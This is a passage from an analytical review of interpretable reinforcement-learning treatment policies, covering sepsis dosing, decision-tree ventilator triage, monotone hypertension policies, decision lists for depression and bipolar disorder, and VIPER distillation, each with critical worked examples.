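The grid of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels is still in use, for example in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead lets the policy choose exact amounts of fluid and vasopressors but allows only a yes-or-no choice for hydrocortisone, a steroid. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both time and dose as continuous.

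An exact dose isn't necessarily a more useful one. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, point out that a policy loses credibility with an experienced clinician when it proposes a change as small as 0.01 milligrams. They studied two vasopressors in septic shock. Vasopressin was either on or off. For norepinephrine, they compared three ways of stating the dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute:

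- continuous, with any value from 0 to 0.5
- blocks, with the same range divided into 3, 5 or 10 fixed doses
- directional, with a change from the current dose in steps of 0.05, up to a limit of 0.1 or 0.2

Suppose a patient is on a dose of 0.20. A continuous policy might recommend 0.213, which few doctors would order. A policy with five blocks might recommend 0.25, and a directional one might recommend "increase by 0.05". The last two lead to the same dose, but the directional version matches how nurses adjust these drugs and makes it more natural to ask why the dose should increase now. It also requires the state to include the current dose, which could encourage the reliance on old doses that Gross found.

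The paper reports that discrete and directional dosing improved "survival probability" by more than 15 per cent compared with continuous dosing, but its results don't support so broad a claim. The measure takes how often the value a model assigned to its own recommendations exceeded the average value it assigned to clinicians' actions, then subtracts 50 per cent. It doesn't show a change in how many patients survived. By this measure continuous dosing gained 6.3 points and the block versions 3.0 to 6.4, so blocks did about as well as exact doses. Only the directional version with the larger limit did much better, at 25.1. A separate model with blocks and a memory of recent hours reached 17.4.

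Even those figures are hard to compare. The clinicians' average value should be the same for every model, since their treatments didn't change, but it ranged from 0.42 to 4.36. The directional version with the best score also recommended vasopressin 97 per cent of the time, while clinicians used it 39 per cent of the time. With the same training settings and the smaller limit of 0.1, the policy recommended it 35 per cent of the time. Changing how the policy could adjust one drug had greatly changed its advice about the other, and a doctor couldn't tell that from a single recommendation.

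Agreement with clinicians can also mislead. The policy matched their norepinephrine dose 56 per cent of the time with three blocks and 13 per cent with ten. Picking a block at random would match about 33 per cent of the time with three blocks and 10 per cent with ten. Wider blocks make agreement easier partly because they require less precision.

Zou and colleagues' results suggest that a designer can use doses a doctor would recognise without losing much estimated value. The limit on dose changes still has to suit the length of a step. With a limit of 0.1 per step, a policy needs three steps to raise norepinephrine from 0.1 to 0.4. That takes three hours if the policy gives advice every hour and twelve if it gives advice every four hours, which could be far too slow for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

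## How does requiring a simple rule change the best policy?

Once a designer has chosen the states, time steps and doses, computing the best policy for a finite MDP is routine. Policy iteration can pick the best action for each state separately, because a choice in one state never restricts the choice in another. The resulting policy is the best available for every patient in the model, regardless of how many patients start in each state.

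A short decision tree does not allow an independent choice of action for each state. It has only a few leaves, the endpoints that specify an action, and all states that reach the same leaf must share an action. Requiring a readable rule therefore changes which actions are best and makes the best rule harder to find.

### Two kinds of patient in one leaf

Suppose states A and B share a leaf, and the tree can assign either action x or action y to that leaf. The table shows the cost of each action, so lower is better.

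| | Cost in state A | Cost in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Action x | 0 | 10 |
| Action y | 4 | 0 |

If 80 per cent of the patients who reach the leaf are in state A, x has an average loss of 2 (0.2 × 10) and y has an average loss of 3.2 (0.8 × 4), so x is better. If only 60 per cent are in state A, the average losses are 4 for x and 2.4 for y, so y is better. x is the better choice whenever the share in state A is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. A policy that distinguished the two states would give x in A and y in B, with no loss.

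The best action in the leaf therefore depends on the mix of patients, which the tree doesn't show. When 80 per cent are in state A, a patient in state B gets x at a cost of 10, although y would have cost nothing. The patient's doctor can read every question that led to x, but part of the reason for x is that most other patients in the leaf are in A. A second hospital with more patients in B might need a different tree, even if its patients respond to treatment in the same way.

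History can matter for the same reason. Suppose half the patients in the leaf have already tried a certain drug, and 80 per cent of them are in state A, compared with 60 per cent of the other half. Overall, 70 per cent are in A, so a tree that ignores the past should choose y, at an average cost of 2.8. Giving x to patients who have tried the drug and y to the rest lowers the average cost to 2.2. In an ordinary MDP, history adds nothing once the state is known. But this tree discards part of the state by treating A and B alike, and the patient's history helps to recover it.

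In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) proved that both effects can occur in tree policies with a separate tree for each decision time. In one of their examples, a rule that uses the patient's history has a cost of 0, while every rule that ignores it has a cost of 4.5. They also proved that there is always a best tree policy that doesn't choose actions at random. In the leaf where 60 per cent of patients are in state A, tossing a coin between x and y would have a cost of 3.2, halfway between 2.4 and 4. Averaging a good action with a worse one can't improve on the good one. This result is useful because a hospital would struggle to defend a guideline that told staff to choose at random.

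### Why copying the best policy can fail

For a single decision, finding the best tree policy is equivalent to finding the best decision tree for sorting labelled cases. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the tree's questions. If the tree is given, choosing the actions for a single decision takes only the kind of averaging done above. With two or more decisions, even choosing the actions can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite a result by Ciocan and Mišić that shows this for problems where the only choice is when to stop.

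Calculating the best unrestricted policy and then fitting a tree to its choices at each decision time can lead to poor early actions. An early action may be best only if the best later actions follow it, and the fitted trees may not give those later actions.

Adding an earlier visit to the example shows this. At the first visit, a doctor chooses between drug P, which has a cost of 0 and leaves half the patients in state A and half in state B, and drug Q, which has a cost of 1 and ends the treatment. An unrestricted policy starts with P, because it can then give x in A and y in B at no cost. But if A and B share a leaf at the second visit, the best shared action is y, which has an average cost of 2. A tree that copies the unrestricted policy still starts with P and has an average cost of 2, while one that starts with Q has a cost of 1.

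Grand-Clément and colleagues avoid this mistake by working backwards:

1. At the last decision time, find the tree with the lowest total cost.
2. Calculate what each state costs under that tree.
3. Move back one decision time. For each state and action, add the immediate cost to the expected later cost under the trees already chosen, and find the tree with the lowest total.
4. Repeat until the first decision.

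If $a_s$ is the action that a tree gives in state $s$, each backward step looks for the tree that minimises

$$\sum_s\Bigl[c(s,a_s)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,v_{t+1}(s')\Bigr],$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $v_{t+1}$ is the later cost under the simple rules already chosen. In the example, the algorithm first chooses y for the shared leaf, then sees that P will cost 2 and correctly picks Q.

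The sum gives every state equal weight, because the algorithm has not yet chosen the earlier actions that determine how many patients will reach each one. It can therefore choose a worse policy. Suppose that P leaves 80 per cent of patients in state A and that Q costs 2.5. Equal weights still favour y in the shared leaf, so the algorithm calculates that P costs 3.2 and chooses Q. The best plan is P followed by x, which costs 2. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe their algorithm as a heuristic and give no guarantee of how close it comes to the best tree policy, so a designer who uses it should simulate the finished policy.

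### Deciding who gets a ventilator

Grand-Clément and colleagues used the algorithm to write rules for allocating ventilators in a pandemic. Staff would have to apply such rules quickly and under great stress, and the public would want to debate them beforehand.

New York State published guidelines for allocating ventilators in 2015, based on the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. When ventilators run out, staff assign each patient a priority when the patient first needs a ventilator, and reassess it after 48 and 120 hours. Patients who score above 11 have the lowest priority at all three times. Patients who score from 8 to 11 and are not improving also have the lowest priority at the two reassessments. Staff can reassign a ventilator from a patient with lower priority to one with higher priority.

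The team had records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020. Of these, 543 died. The hospitals used as many as 253 ventilators at once but never ran out, so they never had to refuse anyone a ventilator. The team built an MDP with the same three decision times as the state guidelines. In its simplest version, the state was the patient's SOFA score and whether it was rising or falling, and the actions were to give (or continue) ventilation or to exclude the patient from it.

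Several assumptions stand in for facts that the records could not supply:

- **Shortage:** the MDP follows one patient at a time. It represents the needs of other patients by raising costs by 10 per cent for each further period on a ventilator.
- **Outcomes:** a death costs 100 and a survival costs 1. If a patient dies after exclusion, the model divides the cost by 1.5, which favours withholding ventilators from patients who would probably die anyway.
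- **Exclusion:** no patient in the records came off a ventilator early because of a shortage. The main results assume that 99 per cent of excluded patients die. The team's clinicians thought 90 or 95 per cent was reasonable, and the researchers report that other values gave similar comparisons.

The resulting tree policy is short. It excludes patients who score 11 or more when they first need a ventilator and patients who score 10 or more at reassessment. The team tested it by repeatedly resampling the 807 patients and simulating a hospital with too few ventilators. The table gives the results for 180 ventilators.

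| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above the recorded 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree policy, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted policy, SOFA only | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of up to 25 per cent in excess deaths, meaning deaths due to the shortage. The table implies reductions of about 22 per cent compared with the state guidelines and 26 per cent compared with first come, first served. The unrestricted policy would save another 5.6 lives, so the tree achieves about three-fifths of the possible improvement on the state guidelines. The algorithm may not have found the best tree, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

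The state guidelines did barely better than first come, first served. More than 40 per cent of the patients they excluded at the first decision would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33 per cent of all patients in the study. A lottery would have done better at that stage. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that if a triage rule saves almost no additional lives, there may be no ethical justification for taking a ventilator away from a patient to follow it. The guidelines' poor performance may be the study's most useful finding, and it doesn't depend on the new tree.

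The size of the tree's advantage is less certain. The team tested the tree on the same 807 patients they had used to calculate it, while the state's experts had written their guidelines years earlier for disasters such as hurricanes and influenza. The tree would probably do worse on new patients. But a rule with two cut-offs can fit few of the quirks of one dataset. The unrestricted policy can make a separate choice for every score, so its lead over the tree may also shrink.

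Trees that used more patient information did no better than the tree that used only SOFA. A tree that also used age led to more deaths, mainly because it excluded about 234 patients on average instead of 192. A tree that could use age, weight and other illnesses did about as well as SOFA alone. With only 807 patients, each extra variable leaves fewer records for estimating what happens in each state. Leaving out age and other illnesses also avoids some serious ethical problems. Diabetes, for example, is more common in poorer communities, so a rule that counted it against patients could deepen inequalities.

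### Never treating a sicker patient less

A designer can restrict the shape of a policy instead of its length. A monotone policy never treats a sicker patient less intensively than a healthier one. If the designer numbers the states from healthiest to sickest and the treatments from mildest to strongest, then $\pi(s)\le\pi(s')$ whenever $s\le s'$. With six states and five treatments, only 210 of the 15,625 possible policies are monotone.

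Garcia, Steimle and colleagues studied monotone policies for treating high blood pressure in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*. These policies never reduce treatment when a patient's condition worsens. A doctor can rely on this even if the policy is long, though they may still need a computer to look up the treatment. As with trees, the choice in one state limits the choices in others, so the best monotone policy depends on which states patients start in.

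Ranking every treatment can be difficult, since two drugs may be about equally strong. Garcia and colleagues therefore also define class-ordered monotone policies, which require the designer to rank only groups of states and groups of treatments. A patient in a sicker group never gets a treatment from a weaker group than a patient in a healthier group does, but the policy need not follow any order within a group. For example, a policy that never reduces the number of drugs after a stroke could still switch the patient to a slightly weaker drug.

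To measure what these restrictions cost, they define the price of interpretability as

$$PI(\Pi_I)=J^{\pi^*}(\alpha)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_I}J^{\pi}(\alpha).$$

Here $J^{\pi}(\alpha)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when the initial mix of patients is $\alpha$, $\pi^*$ is the best unrestricted policy, and $\Pi_I$ is the set of policies the designer counts as interpretable. In the shared-leaf example, with 80 per cent of patients in state A, the price is 2.

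Garcia and colleagues prove that the price of interpretability is never higher for class-ordered monotone policies than for monotone policies, as long as the groups respect the full ranking. Every monotone policy also satisfies the looser class-ordered rule, so the designer can choose from all the same policies and more. Merging neighbouring groups never raises the price either. The proof relies on the class-ordered rule as they programmed it. The written definition in their preprint also requires all patients in a group to get treatments from the same group, which some monotone policies don't do.

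### What the restriction cost in hypertension

Garcia and colleagues tested both types of policy on 4,590 survey records, which represent 66.5 million Americans aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart attack or stroke. Each year for ten years, the policy selects one of 196 combinations of up to five drugs. The reward is quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) minus an allowance for side effects. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less.

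For a 45-year-old non-smoker with mildly raised blood pressure (stage 1 hypertension), the best unrestricted policy gives one drug while the patient is healthy and stops it after a heart attack or stroke, which few doctors would accept. This policy is optimal in the model because the drug does most good by preventing a first event, and its remaining protection after one is worth less than the burden of taking it. The monotone policy keeps the patient on the drug and loses less than 0.0001 QALYs, or under an hour of healthy life.

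The table gives the results for the whole population in QALYs per 100,000 people.

| Group | Monotone policy's gain over 2017 guidelines | Price of monotone policy | Price of class-ordered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,246.46 | 15.55 | 15.38 |
| Elevated blood pressure | 5,569.24 | 33.66 | 33.65 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 7,372.58 | 19.01 | 18.89 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 2,421.70 | 29.54 | 28.66 |

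For the average person, the monotone policy adds about 12 days of healthy life compared with the guidelines, which is about 80 minutes less than the best policy adds. The class-ordered policy adds less than a minute more than the monotone policy. Garcia and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it is too small for a patient to notice.

The monotone policy loses so few QALYs partly because everyone in the main analysis starts out healthy. Its rule about sicker patients matters mostly after a heart attack or stroke, and few people in this model have one within ten years. When a further analysis gave equal weight to every state, the loss rose from about 18 to 129 QALYs per 100,000 people. That is still small compared with the gain over the guidelines, but a clinic for stroke survivors shouldn't rely on the figure for healthy people.

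The loss from requiring a simple rule also depends on how the drugs are ranked. When the researchers ranked them by their effect on diastolic pressure, the lower of the two blood-pressure readings, the loss rose to 71 for the monotone policy but only to about 20 for the class-ordered policy. Groups seem most useful when the designer isn't sure of the ranking.

Another test reversed the order of the states, so that the policy could never treat a sicker patient more intensively. The loss from requiring the rule fell slightly. A small loss in the model therefore doesn't show that a rule makes clinical sense.

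All these estimated losses from requiring a simpler policy come from one model, which may be wrong. If the model understates the benefit of drugs after a stroke, the monotone policy could be better for real patients than the supposedly optimal one. A monotone rule would also have ruled out the sepsis policies that Gottesman and colleagues found, which gave minimal treatment to the sickest patients because of a flaw in the data. But the same rule would rule out the ventilator tree, which withholds treatment from the sickest by design. Whether it makes sense to require more treatment for sicker patients depends on the decision, and clinicians have to settle that before anyone calculates the loss.

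Calculating the policy also requires a complete model of how patients' health changes. Marrero and Yi's algorithm in *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* needs only a simulator. It learns from 100,000 simulated patient histories. In each health state, it tries only treatments that keep the monotone order, given those it last tried in healthier and sicker states. It then uses the estimated values to pick the best monotone policy. Marrero and Yi prove that the result approaches the best monotone policy as the number of simulated histories grows. In their tests on typical patients, the learned policies did better than the 2017 guidelines and lost few QALYs compared with the best policy.

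### Finding the best small tree

Grand-Clément and colleagues' backward algorithm can miss the best tree. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find the best one exactly, at least for small problems. They used a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are yes-or-no choices and the rest are ordinary numbers.

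The ordinary numbers are $x(s,a)$, which count how often patients are in state $s$ and receive action $a$, with later visits discounted. The program maximises the total reward $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}T(s\mid s',a)\,x(s',a)\quad\text{for every }s.$$

In words, the visits to a state must equal the patients who start there, $p_0(s)$, plus those who arrive from other states or stay. The yes-or-no choices specify which variable each question in the tree tests, where the cut-off lies, and which action each leaf gives. The final constraints make $x(s,a)$ zero unless the tree gives action $a$ in state $s$.

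This solves the weighting problem in the backward algorithm. The program chooses the whole tree at once, so it weights each state by how many patients that tree will send there. The solver also tracks the best score that any remaining tree could achieve. When its best tree reaches that score, this proves that no tree of that size is better.

Vos and Verwer tried the method on 13 standard test problems, with trees of at most seven questions. On eight, the best tree they found performed nearly as well as the best unrestricted policy. In one navigation task, a tree that copied the unrestricted policy exactly needed 68 questions, but a seven-question tree did equally well.

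Requiring a simple rule reduced performance much more in a task where an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The best unrestricted policy succeeded 92 per cent of the time, and the seven-question tree from the exact method succeeded 66 per cent of the time. A tree of the same size, trained by imitation of the unrestricted policy, succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. Some of its few questions were about the right-hand side of the lake, which the unrestricted policy often visits but the tree never reaches. A treatment tree could fail in the same way if some of its questions were about kinds of patients that its own earlier choices had made rare.

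Exact search is slow. Within two hours, the solver proved that its tree was the best possible in seven of the 13 problems. On the largest problem, a version of tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states, its tree was still worse than the one learned by imitation when time ran out.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) is one of two papers from 2025 that speed up the search for the best tree. It alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding a better one, much as policy iteration does. In each round, it weights the states by how often the current tree visits them. Xiong and colleagues report that the method runs about ten times faster than earlier ones. It guarantees the best tree in each round for the current value estimates, which is weaker than guaranteeing the best tree overall.

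*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can rule out many trees at once. The program takes a group of possible trees and calculates the best policy in a larger set that includes them and is easier to search. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the whole group. Otherwise, it checks whether a tree of the allowed size can express the policy, and if not, it splits the group and tries again. On one problem with 1.5 million states, this cut an existing tree from 236 questions to 22 with a loss of less than 1 per cent.

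They also found problems in which several policies were equally good but some were simpler than others. In one case, a standard solver returned a best policy that would not fit in a tree with five levels, although another best policy needed only two. A designer who fits a tree to the solver's policy could wrongly conclude that a simple policy must perform worse. Rudin's claim that there is no trade-off holds at least in this case.

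Their trees can also include a random choice, which sometimes makes a shorter tree possible. Randomness can help when the same tree must be used at every step. This doesn't contradict Grand-Clément and colleagues' proof, because the proof allows a different tree at each decision time. Suppose a patient needs treatment x to move from state A to B, then y to recover, and both states fall in the same leaf. Always giving x leaves the patient stuck in B, and always giving y leaves the patient stuck in A. Choosing between x and y by coin toss at each step leads to recovery after four steps on average.

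Some designers still start from the unrestricted policy. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how computer systems should handle surges in demand, fits a tree to a solved policy but weights each error by how much it worsens the result and how often the situation arises. This is better than counting mismatches, but the method calculates the effect of each error as if the best unrestricted actions will follow, so it would make the same mistake with drugs P and Q. The paper sensibly simulates the finished tree to see how it performs.

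These methods can handle the AI Clinician's 750 states, but a readable tree would need questions about readings that a doctor can recognise, not about clusters. As with policy iteration, a tree can be proved best only for the estimated model, not for real patients.

### When a simple rule that people follow is better

A common defense of requiring interpretability is that a slightly worse rule can save more lives if more people follow it. If each doctor or hospital either follows a policy for the whole course of treatment or keeps to usual practice, the policy's benefit is its gain over usual practice multiplied by the share who follow it.

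In the hypertension model, the best policy gains 3,262.01 QALYs per 100,000 people over the guidelines, and the monotone policy gains 3,246.46. If doctors followed the best policy for 80 per cent of their patients, the monotone policy would gain more QALYs as long as they followed it for at least 80.4 per cent. That threshold seems very easy to meet, because doctors are likely to resist the best policy's advice to stop blood-pressure drugs after a stroke.

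The ventilator case is closer. Compared with the state guidelines, the tree saves 8.8 lives and the unrestricted policy saves 14.4. If every hospital followed the tree, they would save as many lives as if 61 per cent followed the unrestricted policy. The unrestricted policy depends only on the SOFA score and its direction, so a hospital could print it as a table. I'm not sure staff would find such a table that much harder to follow than the tree.

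If clinicians accept some recommendations and reject others during the same course of treatment, the resulting mixture can be worse than either the recommended policy or their own, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed. This can happen even with a short tree, because its first action may depend on a later one just as much as a complicated policy's does, and the backward algorithm assumes that staff will follow all the later trees. A designer could use Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's weighted average to calculate the later costs, and then check how the first tree changes.

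The weakest part of the reply is the assumption that people follow simple rules more often. Neither the ventilator study nor the hypertension study measured this. Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment doesn't answer the question either, because all the advice in it came from the same complicated table. Doctors who can read a rule could also reject it more often, which would help when the rule is wrong for the patient, as x is for a patient in state B.

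The argument for a simple rule is stronger for ventilators, because officials need public consent before they take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, and people need to be able to read the rule to debate it. The unreadable policy saved 5.6 more lives than the tree in simulation, but it wouldn't save them in practice if the public rejected it. If the public would accept it, officials who chose the tree would have to explain why a more readable rule justified saving fewer people.

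## How are readable treatment rules learned from patient records?

The methods for finding a small tree or a monotone policy start from a fully specified MDP. A hospital usually has no such model, only records of what clinicians did and how patients fared or, at best, data from a trial. A rule learned from these can be wrong because it is too simple or because the data are misleading, and it is often hard to tell which.

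### Decision lists for a single decision

A decision list is an ordered series of if-then clauses, of which the first that applies gives the treatment. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, published this list for chronic depression:

1. If the somatic anxiety score is above 1 and the retardation score is above 2, give nefazodone.
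2. Otherwise, if the Hamilton anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

Nefazodone is an antidepressant, somatic anxiety means physical symptoms of anxiety, and retardation here means slowness of thought and speech. The data came from 647 patients in a trial that randomly assigned the three treatments. The combination worked best overall in the trial, but it costs more and is more burdensome for patients, so the aim was to find people who would do about as well with a single treatment.

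To compare candidate lists, the method has to estimate how patients would have fared under each one, although many of them received something else. It starts with a regression model that predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment, then corrects the prediction for patients who happened to receive what the list recommends:

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat\mu(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{\hat\omega(x_i,a_i)}\bigl(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

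Here $x_i$ is what is known about patient $i$, $a_i$ is the treatment received, $y_i$ is the outcome, $\hat\mu$ is the predicted outcome and $\hat\omega$ is the probability of receiving that treatment. Suppose the model predicts a depression score of 12 under psychotherapy for three similar patients, each of whom received a different treatment. The patient who had psychotherapy scored 10 and counts as 12 + 3 × (10 − 12) = 6. The other two count as 12, so the average is 10, which matches the observed score. The estimate becomes accurate with enough data if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, and in a randomised trial the probabilities are known.

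A computer then tries every clause with one or two variables and keeps the best. It holds that clause fixed while it looks for the best second clause, and it stops adding clauses when the improvement from another would be too small to distinguish from chance. Finally, it searches for an equivalent list that needs fewer measurements. The depression list uses four of the 50 available variables, and staff need only the first two for patients who meet the first clause.

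Patients treated according to the list would have an estimated average depression score of 12.9, compared with 11.8 under a rule that uses a weighted sum of 24 variables (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues consider the list's quality high, but 1.1 points is a noticeable loss. A clinic would also want to compare both rules with the simplest one, giving everyone the combination.

The loss was much smaller for breast cancer. In 1985, Gail and Simon proposed chemotherapy alone for patients aged 50 or under with a progesterone receptor level of 10 or less, and chemotherapy with tamoxifen for everyone else. The list that Zhang and colleagues learned from 1,164 patients matched that rule in 92 per cent of cases. The list's estimated rate of three-year disease-free survival was 65 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a rule based on a weighted sum of five variables.

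Simulations help to explain the difference. When the best rule was itself a list, the learned lists achieved an average outcome of 2.78, against 2.53 for a linear regression method. When the best rule was a weighted sum of four variables, the lists averaged only 2.89, against 3.37 for the regression method. A list does poorly when many factors each shift the decision slightly in one direction, because each clause can use only two of them.

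### Decision lists for several stages

The same team extended the method to sequences of decisions. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, used a trial of antidepressants for people with bipolar disorder who were already taking mood stabilisers. At the start, the trial assigned half the patients to placebo and a quarter each to the antidepressants bupropion and paroxetine. After six weeks, patients who had not responded to placebo received one of the two drugs at random. The outcome was a depression score at week 12. The learned policy has a list for each stage:

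| Stage | First clause | Second clause | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Depression score above 8.625: bupropion | Depression score 4.875 or less, and race not white: paroxetine | Placebo |
| Week 6, after no response to placebo | Mood elevation score 0.875 or less: bupropion | Depression score above 8.5: bupropion | Paroxetine |

The method works backwards, starting with a flexible model that predicts the week-12 score under each possible drug from everything known at week 6. It uses those predictions to build the second list, then estimates each patient's expected outcome if clinicians followed that list. A second model predicts those expected outcomes using only what was known at week 0, and the method builds the first list from its predictions. The method therefore values each early treatment on the assumption that clinicians will follow the simple second list afterwards, which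 avoids the mistake in the example of drugs P and Q. As in that example, though, the best second list can depend on the mix of patients who reach it, and a new first list could produce a different mix from the one in the trial.

The 2015 algorithm could also miss a good list. Suppose patients with low or high scores do better on drug A and those in a narrow middle band do better on drug B. No single cut-off separates the middle band from the rest, so the 2015 algorithm may stop at "give everyone A". The new algorithm evaluates the first clause as if everyone outside it will get whichever treatment the flexible model predicts is best for them. The clause "if the score is low, give A" then causes no loss, and the next clause can give B to the middle band. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from replacing part of the flexible rule with a clause the "price paid for interpretability". The algorithm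 favours clauses that keep this loss small, cover many patients and use few variables.

Simple lists can do better than complex rules when data are scarce. In a simulation with ten stages, seven treatments and 100 patients, the lists had an average outcome of 23.7, compared with 17.8 for a method based on random forests. With 400 patients, the averages were closer, at 26.8 and 24.7.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the learned lists converge, but the guaranteed rate is slow. As the number of patients $n$ grows, the learned lists differ from the lists the procedure is designed to find in a shrinking share of cases. The bound on that share falls roughly as $n^{-\phi}$, and each clause, including the final "otherwise", multiplies $\phi$ by two-thirds. Errors in a later list also carry back to the earlier one. If $\phi$ would be 0.8 without any clauses, three clauses at each of two stages, as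 in the bipolar policy, reduce it to 0.24 for the second list and 0.07 for the first. Ten times as many patients would then reduce the bound by about 42 per cent for the second list and 15 per cent for the first. This is a worst case, and the error falls much faster if every variable has only a few possible values.

The main weakness of decision lists is that their exact cut-offs hide this uncertainty. Another trial of the same size could easily have produced a cut-off of 7 or 10 instead of 8.625, or a different variable. The bipolar paper presents its two lists without estimating how much patients would gain from them. Zhang and colleagues treat such lists as hypotheses for clinicians to examine and later trials to test, which seems the right use. Because the lists are readable, a committee can see the clause about race, ask whether race stands in for something the trial did not record,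 and reject the clause if nobody has a good answer. The same dependence on race would be easy to overlook in a weighted sum of 24 variables.

### Copying a complex policy into a tree

Distillation, which Kohler and colleagues used to copy neural networks into simpler policies, separates learning a good policy from making it readable. The best-known version for trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make policies easier to verify. The complex policy is the teacher and the tree is the student. VIPER works as follows:

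1. Run the teacher and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to those actions, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it reaches.
4. Look up what the teacher would have done in those states, add the answers to the data, and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

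The weight of a state is the gap between the teacher's value there and the value of the worst action:

$$w(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_a Q^{*}(s,a).$$

If two treatments have values of 80 and 79, the state has a weight of 1. If they have values of 80 and 20, it has a weight of 60, and training will use the tree's few questions to get that state right. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that shows why counting mistakes isn't enough. In it, a policy that departs from the teacher in a tiny share of steps receives no reward because it gets the critical step wrong, while another that departs much more often receives almost the full reward.

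This weighting suits treatment decisions with two options better than those with many. With 25 dose combinations, nearly every state may include one very harmful action, such as a large overdose of fluid, that the tree would never choose. Most states would then have similarly high weights, even though the choice among sensible doses matters in only some states.

VIPER's trees matched their teachers' perfect scores on the video game Pong, a toy version of Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They were about a tenth of the size of trees from DAgger, an earlier method that doesn't use the weights. But "small" here means fewer than 1,000 nodes, which a computer can verify but a doctor couldn't read. Vos and Verwer also showed that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and copying an unrestricted policy can lead to the same mistake as with drugs P and Q.

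Steps 3 and 4 are essential. Suppose the teacher always acts before a patient's blood pressure falls below 60, so its records contain no patients at 55. If the tree acts too late once, the patient reaches 55, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. It is then likely to make another mistake and move further from its training data. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) combines states from the teacher and the tree to stop errors accumulating in this way. When Kohler and colleagues distilled their 40,000 policies, those trained only on the teacher's states did worse than those also trained on the student's states.

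Collecting the states that the student tree reaches requires running it. A game can restart after a crash, but a hospital can't treat patients with an unfinished tree to find its mistakes. Patient records contain only the states that patients reached under clinicians' treatment. Without a simulator, a designer therefore lacks the teacher's states as well as the student's, and can only fit the tree to what the teacher would recommend for patients whom clinicians treated differently.

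*A Dual-Hormone Closed-Loop Delivery System for Type 1 Diabetes* (2019) trained a policy that adjusts hormone doses every five minutes, using a simulator of blood sugar that the FDA has accepted. Sepsis has no comparable simulator. The one researchers commonly use, described in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has 1,440 states and three yes-or-no treatments, and a simulated patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal. Because the treatments have no dose levels, a decision tree trained on this simulator could learn whether to start a vasopressor but not how much to give.

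Researchers can also train a simulator on the records themselves. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for sepsis, with 41 variables, nine treatment combinations and four-hour steps, and uses the simulator to compare policies. A designer could run a student tree in such a simulator. But a confounder missing from the records could bias the teacher and the simulator in the same way, and the tree could then score well in the simulator while copying the teacher's mistake.

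Medical researchers use simpler forms of distillation. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* fits three-level trees to models that predict which patients with one type of heart failure benefit from a drug. The tree for a trial of sildenafil first splits patients by oedema (swelling), and later by body surface area and how well the heart's main chamber empties. Across four trials, the trees agreed with the full models in 78 to 82 per cent of cases. Disagreement in about one case in five would matter more in a long course of treatment, where errors can accumulate.

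### Finding where clinicians disagree

A policy can give advice in only some situations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for situations where clinicians treat similar patients differently and built a policy for those alone. They used records of 15,653 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure, divided into one-hour steps. The possible actions were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or fluids and vasopressors together.

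The team first trained a model to predict clinicians' actions and used it to measure how similar two patients are for treatment purposes. A moment counted as a decision point if at least two actions were each common among very similar patients. The team then grouped these points into decision regions and split any region in which patients who received different treatments differed too much in other ways. They also split regions that patients often left and quickly re-entered, because a policy could otherwise appear to postpone death by repeatedly returning a patient to the same region.

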